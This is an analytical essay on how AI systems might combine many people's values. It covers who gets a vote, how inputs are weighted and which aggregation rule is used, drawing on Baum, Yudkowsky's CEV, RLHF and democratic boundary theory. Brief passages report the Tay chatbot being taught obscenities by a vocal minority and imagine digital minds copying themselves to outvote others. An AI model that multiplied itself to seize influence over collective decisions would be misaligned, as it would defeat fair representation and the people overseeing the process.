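# The designer's discretion in aggregating many people's values for AI: who counts, with what weight, and by which rule

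## What has to be decided before many people's values can be combined?

In artificial intelligence (AI), value aggregation means deriving a system's goals or rules from the values of many people rather than those of one person or a small group. The idea draws on social choice theory, the mathematical study of rules for combining individual preferences into a collective one. It is appealing because an AI that serves a single person adopts that person's mistakes and self-interest along with their better judgement, and may also make the person worse. Dai warns in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* that even an AI that does what people want could give them power so quickly that their moral development fails to keep up.

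Combining many people's values should dilute these errors and temptations. One person's grudge has little influence among thousands of people, and mistakes that point in different directions partly cancel. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2023) suggested on a lecture slide that an AI that learns morality from many people might do better than any one of them, because the errors of individuals are "voted out". This would not remove a prejudice that most people share. But the idea is plausible as a safeguard against one person's errors and interests, and it fits the common view that people should, in fairness, have a say in decisions that affect them.

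### One town, one assistant

The designer is the person or body that sets up how people's values are combined, such as a developer, a research team or a public authority. To see what the designer has to decide, suppose a town buys one AI assistant for its library, schools and clinic, and the council wants the residents to settle how it should behave. One question they disagree on is what the assistant should do when a fifteen-year-old asks a medical question and does not want their parents to know. It could simply answer (Answer), answer while urging the teenager to talk to an adult (Counsel), or decline and send the teenager to a parent (Refer).

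Before anyone votes, the council must fix the franchise, the set of beings whose values count, either directly or through a proxy who speaks for them. It must decide, for example, whether to include teenagers, or people from the next village who use the same clinic. It must also choose a method of elicitation, which is the questions, examples and answer formats it uses to find out what people value. "Should a clinic keep secrets from parents?" and "Should a frightened teenager get a correct answer?" concern the same policy but would probably draw different replies. The council also needs an agenda, the list of options or statements that people may judge. People can choose Counsel only if someone has written it down first. Each person's input needs a weight, which is how much it counts relative to another's. Finally, the council needs an aggregation rule, the procedure that turns all the inputs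 into one result.

Suppose 100 adults take part and rank the three policies as below. The full list of rankings is called the profile, and it is the input to an aggregation rule.

| Adults | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Answer | Counsel | Refer |
| 8 | Counsel | Answer | Refer |
| 17 | Counsel | Refer | Answer |
| 35 | Refer | Counsel | Answer |

If the policy with the most first choices wins, Answer wins with 40, against 35 for Refer and 25 for Counsel. If the council compares the policies two at a time, Counsel wins, beating Answer by 60 to 40 and Refer by 65 to 35. If nobody thinks to put Counsel on the ballot, Refer beats Answer by 52 to 48. If twenty teenagers who all prefer Answer can also vote on those two policies, Answer wins by 68 to 52. Weights can also change the result. Suppose 20 of the adults are parents of teenagers, of whom 14 put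 Refer first, three put Answer first and three put Counsel first. If the council counts the parents' votes double, Refer wins on first choices with 49, against 43 for Answer and 28 for Counsel. The adults' preferences are the same in every case, and a councillor could defend each of these arrangements at a public meeting.

### Where the decisions arise in AI

Much of this already happens in ordinary language model training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that human raters prefer. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the primary strategy of the leading AI companies at the time and sets out its steps. People compare pairs of outputs and pick the one that better meets some criterion, such as being helpful. Engineers fit a second model, the reward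 model, to these picks so that it can score any output. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce outputs with high scores.

In RLHF, the company decides whose values count by recruiting the raters, in several published projects through online labour marketplaces such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. The options they compare are usually a handful of outputs that the model happened to generate. The aggregation rule is harder to identify because nobody wrote one down. The method assumes that all the raters' choices reflect a single true scale of quality, and it treats departures from that scale as noise. When raters disagree because their values differ, fitting one scale still merges those values. Conitzer and colleagues call this a "rather intransparent or flawed" form of aggregation, and note that some standard versions of RLHF implicitly use the Borda count, a points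 system from voting theory. An engineer could therefore use this rule without knowing it. More generally, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that attempts to align AI with human values tend to rely on social aggregation, often only implicitly.

In this field, a constitution is a written set of principles that a developer trains a model to follow. In the original version of the method, the model drafts a response, draws a principle from the list at random, revises the draft to follow it, and repeats. A feedback model then uses the principles to compare pairs of responses, and its judgments replace those of human raters in training the reward model. Whoever drafts the list has to decide who contributes to it and what happens when two principles conflict. The researchers who introduced the method wrote their own list "in a fairly ad-hoc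 way" for research purposes. Drawing principles at random also affects how much weight each concern gets. If every principle has the same chance, a concern that appears in two wordings comes up twice as often as a concern that appears in one. Anthropic and OpenAI have since run experiments with public input, and both faced the same decisions as the town.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky (2004) proposed for a future superintelligence, is far more speculative. The AI would act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer, where those wishes agree. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so there is a good sense in which Fred wants box B. CEV extrapolates people's wishes instead of eliciting them, so somebody must specify how far to carry each person's thinking and in which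 direction. Somebody must also decide how to measure agreement. Yudkowsky did not want a head count. He thought a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60%, and that blocking an outcome should take less agreement than bringing one about. Before he finished the essay, he had demoted these rules to optional parts of the starting design, which suggests how much was his to decide. He acknowledged that "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," and others dispute his choice to count humankind as it exists today.

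### Baum's argument

Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) turned that remark into a systematic objection to CEV and to "bottom-up ethics", the idea that an AI should learn its ethics from the people around it, much as a child does. Baum pointed out that both are forms of social choice, although their literatures had hardly mentioned it. The journal accepted the paper in September 2017, before RLHF had become the usual way to train language models.

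Baum starts from the premise that society has many aggregate ethical views, one for each way of combining what individuals think. An instruction to follow society's values is therefore incomplete until someone settles three matters, which he calls standing, measurement and aggregation. Standing is the franchise, or whose views count. Measurement is elicitation, or how those views are identified, and it includes much of the agenda. Aggregation covers both the weights and the rule for combining the views.

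On standing, he considers a self-driving car that learns how to drive from its occupants. They gain from speed, while nearly everyone else gains from lower energy use. One engineering study found that programming alone can change a vehicle's energy efficiency per mile by 13%. A designer who lets the car learn from its passengers has given everyone else no say, perhaps without thinking about ethics at all.

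Baum's argument about measurement is the strongest part of the paper, because it applies even when only one person's values count. An environmentalist who drives fast would appear to value speed if her car inferred her values from her driving, but efficiency if it gave her a questionnaire. Either could be presented as her true view. Baum's numerical example concerns discount rates, which measure how fast a gain or loss shrinks in importance the further away it is in time. A review of 41 studies of human time preference reported rates from −6% to infinity. At −6% a year, a harm ten years away counts almost twice as much as the same harm today (1/0.94¹⁰ ≈ 1.86), while at an infinite rate it counts for nothing. Some of that spread arises because some studies asked about money and others about health, but Baum attributes much of it to how researchers measured the rates.

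Baum argues that CEV-style extrapolation does not escape the problem, since there are many ways to idealise a person. Yudkowsky wanted the imagined reflection to happen in groups, because he thought social forces contribute to niceness. Baum answers that groups are also prone to groupthink and favouritism, and that much of the best moral philosophy came from people working largely alone. Longer thought can also lead to conclusions most people would not want, as when the philosopher David Benatar came to believe that humans should stop having children.

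Baum's most telling case for aggregation is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter and that learned from the users who talked to it. Each interaction counted, so the users who interacted most had the most influence, and a vocal minority soon taught it to produce obscenities. Baum found no indication that Microsoft was trying to build an ethics out of public input, but by counting every interaction, the company had still set how much weight each user got.

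Baum argues that designers cannot leave these decisions to the process itself or "let the AI figure it out", because the decisions concern how the AI would do the figuring. A process can consider who should have standing only in the way its initial set-up allows. A vote on who may vote, for example, already needs voters, and women in the United States first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Yudkowsky hoped that CEV would rewrite itself, but he agrees that it needs a starting point: "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum." They differ on how long the starting point matters. Yudkowsky thought that different starting definitions might all lead to essentially the same end or might settle into different ones, and he did not claim to know which. Baum's regress shows that someone must choose first, but leaves open whether that choice determines the final result.

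Baum thinks some of the options would be catastrophic. A superintelligence that gave no standing to future people, or that measured human values in a way that ignored the future, could lavish the world's resources on people alive today. If AI systems had standing and an equal vote each, copies of one program could outvote everybody else. These thought experiments concern machines far more powerful than a town's assistant, and a town that dislikes its result can vote again.

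The strength of the case for aggregation depends on why designers want it. Some want to avoid ethical questions altogether, and Baum's argument shows that they cannot. Others trust the wisdom of crowds, but they need a standard for judging which results are better, and taking that standard from the crowd would be circular. Those who think that people deserve a say keep a weaker version of their case, because Baum allows that aggregation can reduce how far designers impose their own views, though it cannot stop them from imposing some. He adds that designers who reject aggregation face similar questions. A designer who programs an AI to maximise welfare must also decide whether future people count, and that AI may act just as an aggregating AI would if both include them. He concludes that these questions may matter more than whether to use social choice at all. However, Baum gives too little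 attention to his own point that aggregation can reduce designers' influence. People who want that reduction do not need the influence to disappear. A council that chooses the voters and the rule, and must then accept the result, has less control than a council that writes the policy itself.

### Three versions of one thesis

A stronger claim, similar to Baum's, is that whoever makes these decisions regains the power that aggregation was meant to spread. It combines three claims that need different evidence.

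The weakest claim is that the choices are unavoidable. Baum's regress argument establishes this about as firmly as an argument in this area can, but it doesn't show how much the choices matter.

A stronger claim is that the choices change the outcome. Whether they do depends on how people disagree. If all 100 adults in the town had put Counsel first, neither the weights nor any reasonable rule could have dislodged it, and Baum himself says that aggregation is irrelevant where measurement finds consensus. (A ballot without Counsel on it would still have done the job.)

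The strongest claim is that the chooser can steer the choices towards an outcome wanted in advance. Power returns to the designer in any useful sense only if such steering is possible, and it takes foresight. A councillor who had seen the table of rankings could have delivered any of the three policies, but would have been guessing without it. In the case of Tay, choices changed the outcome without anyone at Microsoft steering towards it.

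Seth Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, argues that designers can manipulate the aggregation to get the result they prefer. They can do this crudely, by asking loaded questions or including only their allies. They can also do it without visible wrongdoing. Several ways of setting up the aggregation are usually defensible, so designers can estimate which of these would produce the result they want, then adopt it and cite the respectable principle behind it. Baum's evidence comes mainly from politics, where gerrymandering is frequent and American parties' positions on statehood for the District of Columbia have matched their electoral interests. He also writes that few working AI systems are based on social choice and that most of those serve research, so he shows that there is an opportunity for abuse but doesn't document actual cases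 in AI. If Conitzer and colleagues are right about the aggregation hidden in RLHF, though, this opportunity is much more common than he supposes.

On a more relaxed view, discretion within a fair procedure is ordinary and harmless. Every election has officials who keep the register, print the ballot and run the count, and few people conclude that the officials govern. Yudkowsky roughly agrees. He accepts that programmers' choices will make huge differences, but holds that programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else and can act as they would want another person to act in their place. Their choices would also concern mathematical definitions and training methods, which are far from the usual objects of political struggle. Conitzer and colleagues rely less on the designers' conscience. They treat the choices as research questions with better and worse answers, some of which can be judged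 without considering who wins. Suppose three evaluators would honestly rate a response 3, 6 and 6. If the rule takes the average, the first can lower the result from 5 to 4 by reporting 0. If it takes the median, the result stays at 6. This resistance to exaggeration is a reason to prefer the median, whatever one thinks of the response.

The critics and those who take the relaxed view agree that someone must choose, and Yudkowsky does not deny that the choice can matter a great deal. They disagree about what constrains the chooser. Elections have courts and rival parties to police the officials, yet gerrymandering persists, so it is easier to defend calling the designer's discretion "ordinary" than calling it "harmless". The comparison with elections also assumes that outsiders can see the settings and object to them, but in RLHF even the designers may not have seen them.

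## Who counts, and who may decide who counts?

Election officials are given a list of eligible voters, but the designer of an AI that combines people's values must first decide whom to include. A vote cannot settle this, because a vote on who may vote already needs voters, and choosing them by another vote would raise the same problem. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. In 1970 the political scientist Robert Dahl described it as "almost totally neglected by all the great political philosophers". In 1983 Frederick Whelan concluded that democratic theory cannot solve it, because democracy is a way for a group to make decisions, so the group must already be defined.

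Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, illustrates the difficulty with a referendum on a treaty to end the conflict in Northern Ireland. The electorate could be Northern Ireland alone, or it could include the rest of the United Kingdom and the Irish Republic. An old-style Unionist sees the United Kingdom as the natural unit, while an Irish nationalist sees its borders as a kind of international gerrymandering. Both may be dedicated democrats, but the referendum will persuade only the side that already accepts its electorate.

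Arrhenius nevertheless thinks that Whelan gave up too early. He distinguishes democracy as a practical method of making decisions from democracy as an ideal for judging such methods. Utilitarians likewise hold that the best action maximises well-being, but tell people to keep promises and obey the law because nobody can calculate the consequences of every act. Arrhenius suggests that the democratic ideal is a just distribution of influence, and that this ideal can itself specify who should have influence. If he is right, the regress that voting cannot end can be ended by argument. The designer still has to choose which argument to accept, and the usual candidates lead to very different lists of who counts.

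### Four registers for one assistant

Suppose a company wants the public to decide the rules for its AI assistant, which people use on every continent. Employers use the assistant to rank job applicants, and one proposed rule would stop it from marking applicants down for gaps in their work history.

The company could ask the citizens of its own country. A register of them already exists, and their government can regulate the company. As Fung and Gray observe in their introduction to a volume on democratic inclusion, many theories of democracy presume a fixed set of citizens in a fixed territory. But job applicants in other countries would have no say in a rule that could keep them from being hired. Arrhenius imagines a referendum on where the United States should hold nuclear tests. Fallout from tests over Nevada would harm only Americans, while fallout from tests next to the Mexican border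 would blow into Mexico and harm only Mexicans. Americans vote for the border, and if only citizens count, that result is democratically impeccable. The citizens of the company's country could likewise vote for a careful assistant at home and a careless one for export.

Asking the users instead would include people abroad, but in this vote it would favor employers, who are users, over the applicants they rank, many of whom are not. The passengers in Baum's self-driving car had the same advantage over everyone outside it. The company would also change who gets a vote whenever it set a price, added a language or left a market, because those decisions determine who its users are.

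A third answer, the all-subjected principle, gives a say to everyone who is subject to a government's authority. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, connects it with the historical extension of the vote and quotes Olympe de Gouges, the French revolutionary feminist, who argued that women who could be sent to the scaffold should also be able to sit in the legislature. The principle fits a private assistant poorly, because the company is not a government and nobody has a duty to obey its product. It could be read narrowly to cover only people who have accepted the company's terms, which again means the users, or broadly to cover anyone about whom the assistant makes a decision, including the applicants. Even the broader reading would leave out people who are affected indirectly. Arrhenius gives the example of the Danes, who are not subject to Swedish law although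 Swedish nuclear reactors stood just across the water from Copenhagen.

Arrhenius favours the all-affected principle, which holds that people should have influence over decisions that relevantly affect them. Icelanders have no claim to a say in the school curriculum of Waco, Texas, but they do have a claim to a say in the teachers' use of hair spray if it destroys the ozone layer. On this principle, both the employers and the applicants would vote on the assistant's rule. The principle explains what seemed wrong with the other three registers, but it also requires the designer to decide what counts as an effect. Lagerspetz points out that a religious fundamentalist may feel harmed by the thought of his neighbours' homosexual relationships. Similarly, a believer on another continent might be distressed to hear that an assistant had explained contraception to a stranger. The designer must then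 either give a say to everyone with an opinion or deny that the believer is affected, which means taking a position on what people's real interests are.

### From the affected to everyone

Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the all-affected principle includes far more people than its supporters expect. His argument, as Lagerspetz reconstructs it, starts from the fact that who is affected often depends on what is decided. Suppose the company can afford one improvement, either better medical answers in Bengali or better help with Brazilian tax returns. Choosing the medical answers would change things only for Bengali speakers, and choosing the tax help would change things only for Brazilians. If only the people affected by the actual decision could vote, no one would know who they were until the vote was over, and whichever group lost would have been excluded.

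The natural fix is to include everyone whom any of the possible decisions would affect. That could include almost anybody, because the company could have spent the money on something else that benefited them, just as anyone could with their own money or time. Goodin accepts this conclusion, writing that in principle we should give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in ...". This is less startling for a system that people use all over the world than for a school board in Waco.

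Goodin concedes that such a franchise is impractical and proposes that institutions approximate it. Lagerspetz replies that nobody can approximate an ideal without some measure of closeness to it. If all humanity cannot vote on a decision, a nation is not necessarily a better substitute than a town, since the reasons against a world vote may also count against a national one. People wanted the principle in order to draw boundaries, but Goodin's version draws none, so a company that cannot consult everybody cannot use it to decide whether to consult its users, its home country or a few hundred people chosen by lot.

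Lagerspetz also worries about giving too many people a vote. Goodin thought this harmless. If a thousand people have a stake in a decision and a million do not, he argued, the million will vote more or less at random, their votes will cancel out, and the thousand will decide. But even if the million did vote at random, one side would commonly end up several hundred votes ahead, and sometimes well over a thousand, so a unanimous thousand would still lose about one time in six. Lagerspetz objects that people without a stake vote on prejudices, mistakes and opinions about how others should live, rather than at random. The way an assistant describes the rites of a small religious community matters greatly to its members, and a world vote would let people who know the community only by rumour decide the question.

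*Defining the demos* (2012) argues that democratic procedures express the agency of a people, so only agents can have a vote, which excludes many beings that have interests. On this view, what a group of voters may permissibly do matters more than who belongs to it. For the assistant, that would mean fixed limits to protect outsiders, whoever votes on the remaining rules. Such limits would handle Arrhenius's nuclear example well, because Mexicans need protection from the fallout more than they need a vote. But someone has to write the limits, and for a private AI system that would usually be the designer again.

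### Yudkowsky's circle of living humans

Yudkowsky would count nearly the same people as Goodin, but his reasons have more to do with avoiding conflict. His proposal would extrapolate the wishes of every human now alive. One of his stated aims in 2004 was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's initial design. To find a design that rivals could accept, he imagined asking people for advice in which they could not name themselves, so someone who wanted to own the world could not recommend himself. He applied the same test to a hypothetical team of al-Qaeda programmers who sincerely feared making a mistake. They could not expect him to consult only Muslims, and he could not expect them to leave Muslims out, so each side would advise the other to consult the whole world.

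The test rules out self-serving names but allows many general categories, such as "every human alive" and "every creature that can suffer". In 2004, Yudkowsky chose the first, narrower category and let the extrapolated majority decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees in the next round. He explained the choice more fully in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online Arbital reference entry that he edited with others and last revised in 2023.

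The entry gives three reasons for leaving other mammals out. First, we might be wrong that they matter morally, and giving them a permanent vote would build in the error. If they do matter, extrapolated humans would discover this on reflection. Second, extrapolated animals might want things that we would regret having granted. Third, it is fairer for people who want animals protected to use some of their own influence to achieve it than to have that outcome imposed from the start on people who disagree. Yudkowsky expects this to take little influence, because hardly anyone would gain much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligence, so a small minority that felt strongly could prevent it.

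He concedes that the first two reasons would equally justify extrapolating only the people who build the AI, since they too might be mistaken in thinking that everyone else should count, and everyone else might turn out to want something horrible. The case for including all living humans therefore depends on the fairness argument and on politics. Unlike other mammals, living humans fund the project, permit it to go ahead and get angry at being left out. He also considers "the people who are still alive" a Schelling point, an option that people can converge on without bargaining because it stands out.

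This explanation doesn't easily account for including humans who also lack power. Very young children and tribes that have never heard of AI cannot object to anything the designers do. Yudkowsky includes them because ignoring the wishes of powerless living people would be the act of a "jerk", because they will live in the resulting future, because their relatives might take offence, and because including them keeps the boundary simple. But a chimpanzee will also live in that future and has human friends who might take offence. If kindness to the powerless is a reason for inclusion, a lack of political power can't be the reason for leaving animals out, so the case for excluding them rests mostly on simplicity.

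A commenter on the Arbital page doubts that the boundary is obvious. People could argue for giving equal weight to everyone now alive, to every creature that can be extrapolated, or to all humans who have ever lived. They could also argue for counting the future generations who would have existed, or for weighting people by their present influence. The commenter thinks none of these is a strong Schelling point. The essay *CEV: a utilitarian critique* calls the set of minds "totally arbitrary". That is too strong, because a boundary that avoids a war has something in its favour. But this advantage depends on who is able to start the war, so a different balance of power would favour a different boundary.

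In 2004 Yudkowsky also worried that a selfish majority of the living, even after extrapolation, might rewrite the system to count only themselves. He later proposed a check by the people who contributed to the project. The AI would extrapolate everyone's volition, then extrapolate the contributors' volition, weighted by how much each had contributed, and use the second result to approve or reject the first. After a rejection, the AI would start again from all humans but leave out any part of their extrapolated wills that would act with no concern for others if given unchecked power. A second rejection would shut the system down. The contributors' power is limited, because they could veto a future but not design one. Even so, a small group that includes the designers would be judging the result for everyone.

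### Moret's sentientist alternative

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (2023), the philosopher Adrià Moret objects to making animals and future digital minds depend on human concern at all. Moret imagines two other versions of Yudkowsky's proposal, one that extrapolates only the values of the chief executive of the company that builds the AI, and one that extrapolates only men's values. After enough reflection, the executive might care about everyone as much as about himself, and men might care equally about women. Most people would still reject both versions, because those left out should not have to rely on that possibility. Moret argues that sentient non-humans, those that can have good or bad experiences, are in the same position when only humans count.

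He thinks their position is worse. People tend to care more about those who are close and similar to them, and humans already cause animals immense suffering for the pleasure of eating them. He suggests that if men had treated women as factory farms treat chickens, we would trust the men-only version even less. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it concerns what people want today, while the proposal concerns what they would want after long reflection. Moret admits that nobody knows how the extrapolation would turn out. His case relies on the size of the possible harm. Even a small chance of human indifference would be very serious if it could lead, for example, to simulations containing vast numbers of suffering minds.

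Moret's alternative is sentientist coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would do what all present and future sentient beings would agree they want after much longer thought under better conditions. A being would qualify if it had a non-negligible chance of being sentient. Yudkowsky argues that animals should stay out because we might be wrong about them, but Moret argues that uncertainty is a reason for caution when an action may harm someone who matters.

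The obvious worry about Moret's scheme is what extrapolated animals, especially predators, would want. Moret replies that the predators' potential victims would have votes too, and that the desire to escape extreme suffering is probably the strongest any creature can have. Another objection is that most people would vote against the scheme. He answers that a superintelligence would affect every sentient being, so the all-affected principle gives them all a say. This extends the principle well beyond its usual range. Lagerspetz reads it as applying only to those who can act politically, which excludes animals.

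Moret's doubts are more practical. An AI that came close to his goal but missed it could do more damage than one with a cruder aim. It might, for example, create great numbers of digital minds because it valued them, and then fail to recognise their suffering. Imposing the scheme on people who strongly preferred to count only humans' values could also provoke a backlash that left animals worse off. He concludes that it is unclear whether anyone should try to implement it. The extrapolation is a further difficulty, because a squirrel has never considered how a civilisation should be run. The views of a squirrel that had "thought longer" would therefore come mostly from the method the designers used to extend its thinking.

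### Speaking for those who cannot take part

Less ambitious schemes that use a proxy for an absent party face a similar problem. The proxy has to guess what that party wants, and the designer has to choose the proxy and its instructions.

Baum says about a quarter of the world's people are under fifteen and thinks that leaving children out may do little harm if their parents have a say. Parents usually want their children to thrive, but they can also be the opposing party, as in the town's dispute over whether an assistant should answer a teenager's medical question in confidence. When twenty teenagers voted for themselves, Answer beat Refer by 68 to 52. If each of the twenty parents had cast a teenager's vote according to their own view, Refer would have won with at least 66 of the 120 votes. An infant's proxy must also decide whether to speak for the child who exists now or for the adult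 it may become. Yudkowsky thought that extrapolating a six-month-old's mind by itself might never lead to an adult, because the expectation that infants will grow up comes from their genes and their parents, not from their own psychology. The designer chooses the age below which a proxy votes for a child, and whether the proxy serves the child's wishes or its interests.

We know at least some of the opinions of the dead. Yudkowsky concedes that their values would be less alien than those of animals, and that some of them contributed to the work that a project builds on. He still leaves them out because the living can choose to include them, and the dead will not complain if they are excluded. A proxy for the dead would have to decide whether to report what they believed or guess what they would believe now. An ancient Greek, to take Yudkowsky's example, might have asked an AI for glorious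 deaths in battle, but might have changed his mind after learning what later generations learned. The surviving evidence also comes disproportionately from people who could write and whose papers somebody kept, so whoever selects the archive has much of the influence intended for the dead.

Future people raise a harder problem, because the decision may determine who they are. Suppose an AI that helps to plan cities can encourage either dense towns and large families or scattered villages and small ones. Different people will be born in each case, and they will probably like the way of life they grew up with. A proxy will therefore endorse the towns if it consults the first population and the villages if it consults the second. Goodin's difficulty was that nobody can tell who is affected until the decision has been made, whereas here nobody can tell who will exist. The proxy has to choose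 which possible people to represent, and that choice may determine the result of the vote.

The number of future people is another obstacle. In 2004 Yudkowsky wrote of a future containing trillions of lives or many more, against six billion people then living. If only one trillion future people had a vote each, the living would hold 0.6% of the votes and the proxy would decide everything. Giving the proxy a fixed share, such as a tenth of the total, avoids this, but then the designer has to pick the share. Yudkowsky would rely on living people's concern for future generations, while Baum points to research finding that people generally value future generations less than the present one. Representation might still lead to better decisions, but Lagerspetz notes that it is not participation, because the unborn cannot authorise their representative. It follows that they cannot dismiss one who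 serves them badly either. Moret proposes adding each being to the franchise when it comes into existence. This avoids guessing at the wishes of people who may never be born, but it lets those who already exist decide who else will exist.

A proxy for animals knows who they are but has to work out what would be good for them. Moret thinks it plausible that suffering is very common in wild animals' lives and may even predominate. A proxy who agreed might vote to reduce wild populations, while one who valued flourishing ecosystems would vote to protect the same animals. The designer must also decide how likely a creature must be to be sentient before it counts. If a slight chance is enough, insects probably qualify, and if each individual gets an equal vote, the proxy for insects would outvote all the others.

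Digital minds that can feel may never exist, but if they did, they would undermine the rule of one vote per mind. Moret, citing the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, notes that copying such a mind would take far fewer resources than human reproduction does. Suppose a proposal leads by 600 votes to 400, and the minority includes one digital mind with a vote. If it copies itself and all the copies keep doing the same, eight doublings produce 256 of them. The minority then wins by 655 to 600, even though no one has changed their vote and each copy is a separate mind with as good a claim to a vote as the original.

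Designers could make the copies share a single vote, but copies that lead separate lives will come to disagree, and someone has to decide when they have become different individuals. Designers could instead close the voter register on a certain date, but minds created later would then have no say, however badly people treated them. A third option, which is in effect Moret's approach, is to let existing voters control the creation of new ones. He introduced it because an AI told to satisfy all the minds that will exist after it acts could create enormous numbers of minds with simple wishes and satisfy those. He trusts extrapolated voters to foresee and avoid this danger. They would probably refuse to create voters who would outvote them all, but a majority might still be glad to create some who agreed with it. A company that trained digital minds could gain votes even more directly, because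 it would have shaped their preferences.

### One question, three majorities

Changing who gets a vote can change the result even if everyone's preferences stay the same. Suppose a company's AI advises poultry farms around the world and can recommend either larger living areas for hens (Space) or the cheapest eggs (Price). The company's home country has 100 citizens, of whom 60 prefer Space and 40 prefer Price. The 300 people in the rest of the world are poorer, and they prefer Price by 210 to 90. There are also 600 hens, whose proxy casts all their votes for Space.

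| Franchise | Space | Price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens of the company's country | 60 | 40 | Space |
| All humans | 150 | 250 | Price |
| All humans and represented hens | 750 | 250 | Space |

The hens' votes depend on what their proxy believes and which hens the proxy speaks for, even though it is hard to imagine a hen preferring less room. Cheaper eggs would lead farmers to keep more hens. A proxy who also spoke for these additional hens, and who believed that even a cramped life was worth living, might vote for Price, which would then win by 850 to 150. The result also depends on how much a hen's vote counts. The example gives it the same weight as a person's, but with the original proxy, Space wins as long as each hen's vote is worth more than a sixth of a person's.

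The company might try to avoid responsibility by asking the voters which franchise to use. If voters care only about the policy, each of the three electorates would vote to keep its own franchise, so the answer depends on which electorate the company asks. The 60 citizens who want Space have no reason to change a citizens-only franchise that already gives it to them. Among all humans, the 250 who want Price would refuse to admit the hens. If the hens can already vote, the majority for Space has no reason to remove them.

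## How do weights change the result?

In the poultry vote, each hen's vote counted as much as a person's. A designer who uses equal weights still has to choose what to count equally. The United Nations General Assembly gives one vote to each state, and a shareholders' meeting usually gives one to each share. A company that collects views on its AI assistant could give equal weight to each person, each country or each judgement that a rater submits. Most people would expect it to give equal weight to each person. *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision Making* notes that political theorists widely treat equal weight for each individual's opinion as the defining feature of democracy, and quotes Dahl on the judgement that all human beings are "of intrinsically equal worth". But someone can believe that everyone's life matters equally and still think that a patient should have more say over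 an operation than the neighbours do.

### Grounds for unequal weight

Brighouse and Fleurbaey develop that thought in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), arguing that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stake in it. On this view, one person, one vote suits major elections, where citizens have roughly comparable stakes, but it may not suit other decisions. If 60 employers oppose the rule against marking job applicants down for gaps in their work history and 40 applicants support it, the rule fails with equal votes. If votes are weighted by stake, it passes when an applicant's stake is more than one and a half times an employer's, so the designer has to judge how much a lost job matters compared with a poor hire.

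Brighouse and Fleurbaey define interests broadly, but in typical uses of their principle nobody gains power just by feeling strongly about a matter that hardly affects them. Someone other than the voters must then assess everyone's interests. Philosophers who want voting power to depend on how much a decision affects each person also disagree about the formula. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby defend a different criterion, which they connect with personal autonomy, and argue that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's view faces serious objections.

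A designer who distrusts outside assessors could ask people how much they care and give more weight to those who care more. The best argument for this is that a simple majority ignores how strongly people feel, so 51 people with a faint preference can defeat 49 whose livelihoods depend on the result. But people would then have a reason to exaggerate how much they care.

Expertise is a good reason for unequal weight where a question has a right answer. Suppose a doctor judges correctly nine times in ten whether a medical answer is safe, laypeople judge correctly six times in ten, and they all err independently. If safe and unsafe answers are equally common, each person's weight should be proportional to the logarithm of their odds of being right. That is ln 9 ≈ 2.20 for the doctor and ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 for a layperson, so the doctor should outweigh five laypeople who disagree, but not six. Calculating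 these weights requires a record of how often each person was right, and nobody can compile one for a question like whether a clinic should put a teenager's privacy ahead of a parent's wishes.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) makes a similar distinction for the people who rate AI outputs. Designers should pick raters well placed to know the answer if they want evidence, and use a random, representative process if the raters' authority comes from standing in for the public. A medical question and a privacy question may therefore need different raters, even in the same training run.

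Unequal weights can also make representation more equal by correcting for groups that are underrepresented in a sample. If people over 60 make up 30% of the public but 10% of the raters, counting each of them three times and everyone else about 0.78 times restores their share. This assumes that the older people who signed up to rate chatbots think like those who did not. It also triples the influence of any older rater whose views are unusual for that group.

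### Comparing strength of feeling

Even when everyone answers honestly, weighting by strength of preference has a deeper problem than exaggeration. Suppose three people rate policies X and Y from 0 to 10. The designer can add up the raw ratings, or first rescale each person's ratings so that their lowest becomes 0 and their highest becomes 1.

| Person | X, raw | Y, raw | X, rescaled | Y, rescaled |
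|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 12 | 1 | 2 |

X wins on the raw ratings because A prefers X by ten points, while B and C each prefer Y by two. Rescaling makes all three gaps the same size, so each of B's and C's points counts five times as much as one of A's, and Y wins. Y wins whenever each of their points counts more than two and a half times as much as one of A's.

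The ratings do not determine that exchange rate. B may hardly care which policy wins, or may care as much as A but dislike using extreme numbers. Watching B choose would not help, because B picks Y over X in either case. Offering B gambles between several policies would reveal only how strong B's preferences are relative to one another, because B would make the same choices if all of B's feelings were twice as strong. To compare B with A, the designer has to add an assumption that cannot come from the data.

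Raw sums assume that a point means the same to everyone, while rescaling assumes that everyone has equally much to gain between their worst option and their best. The second assumption seems unfair if A needs X to keep a home and B and C merely find Y more convenient. Rescaling also makes the result depend on which options are included. If the designer adds a policy Z that all three people rate 0, Z becomes the lowest point on B's and C's scales, and X rises to two thirds. X now beats Y by 2.33 to 2, although nobody wants Z or has changed their mind about X or Y.

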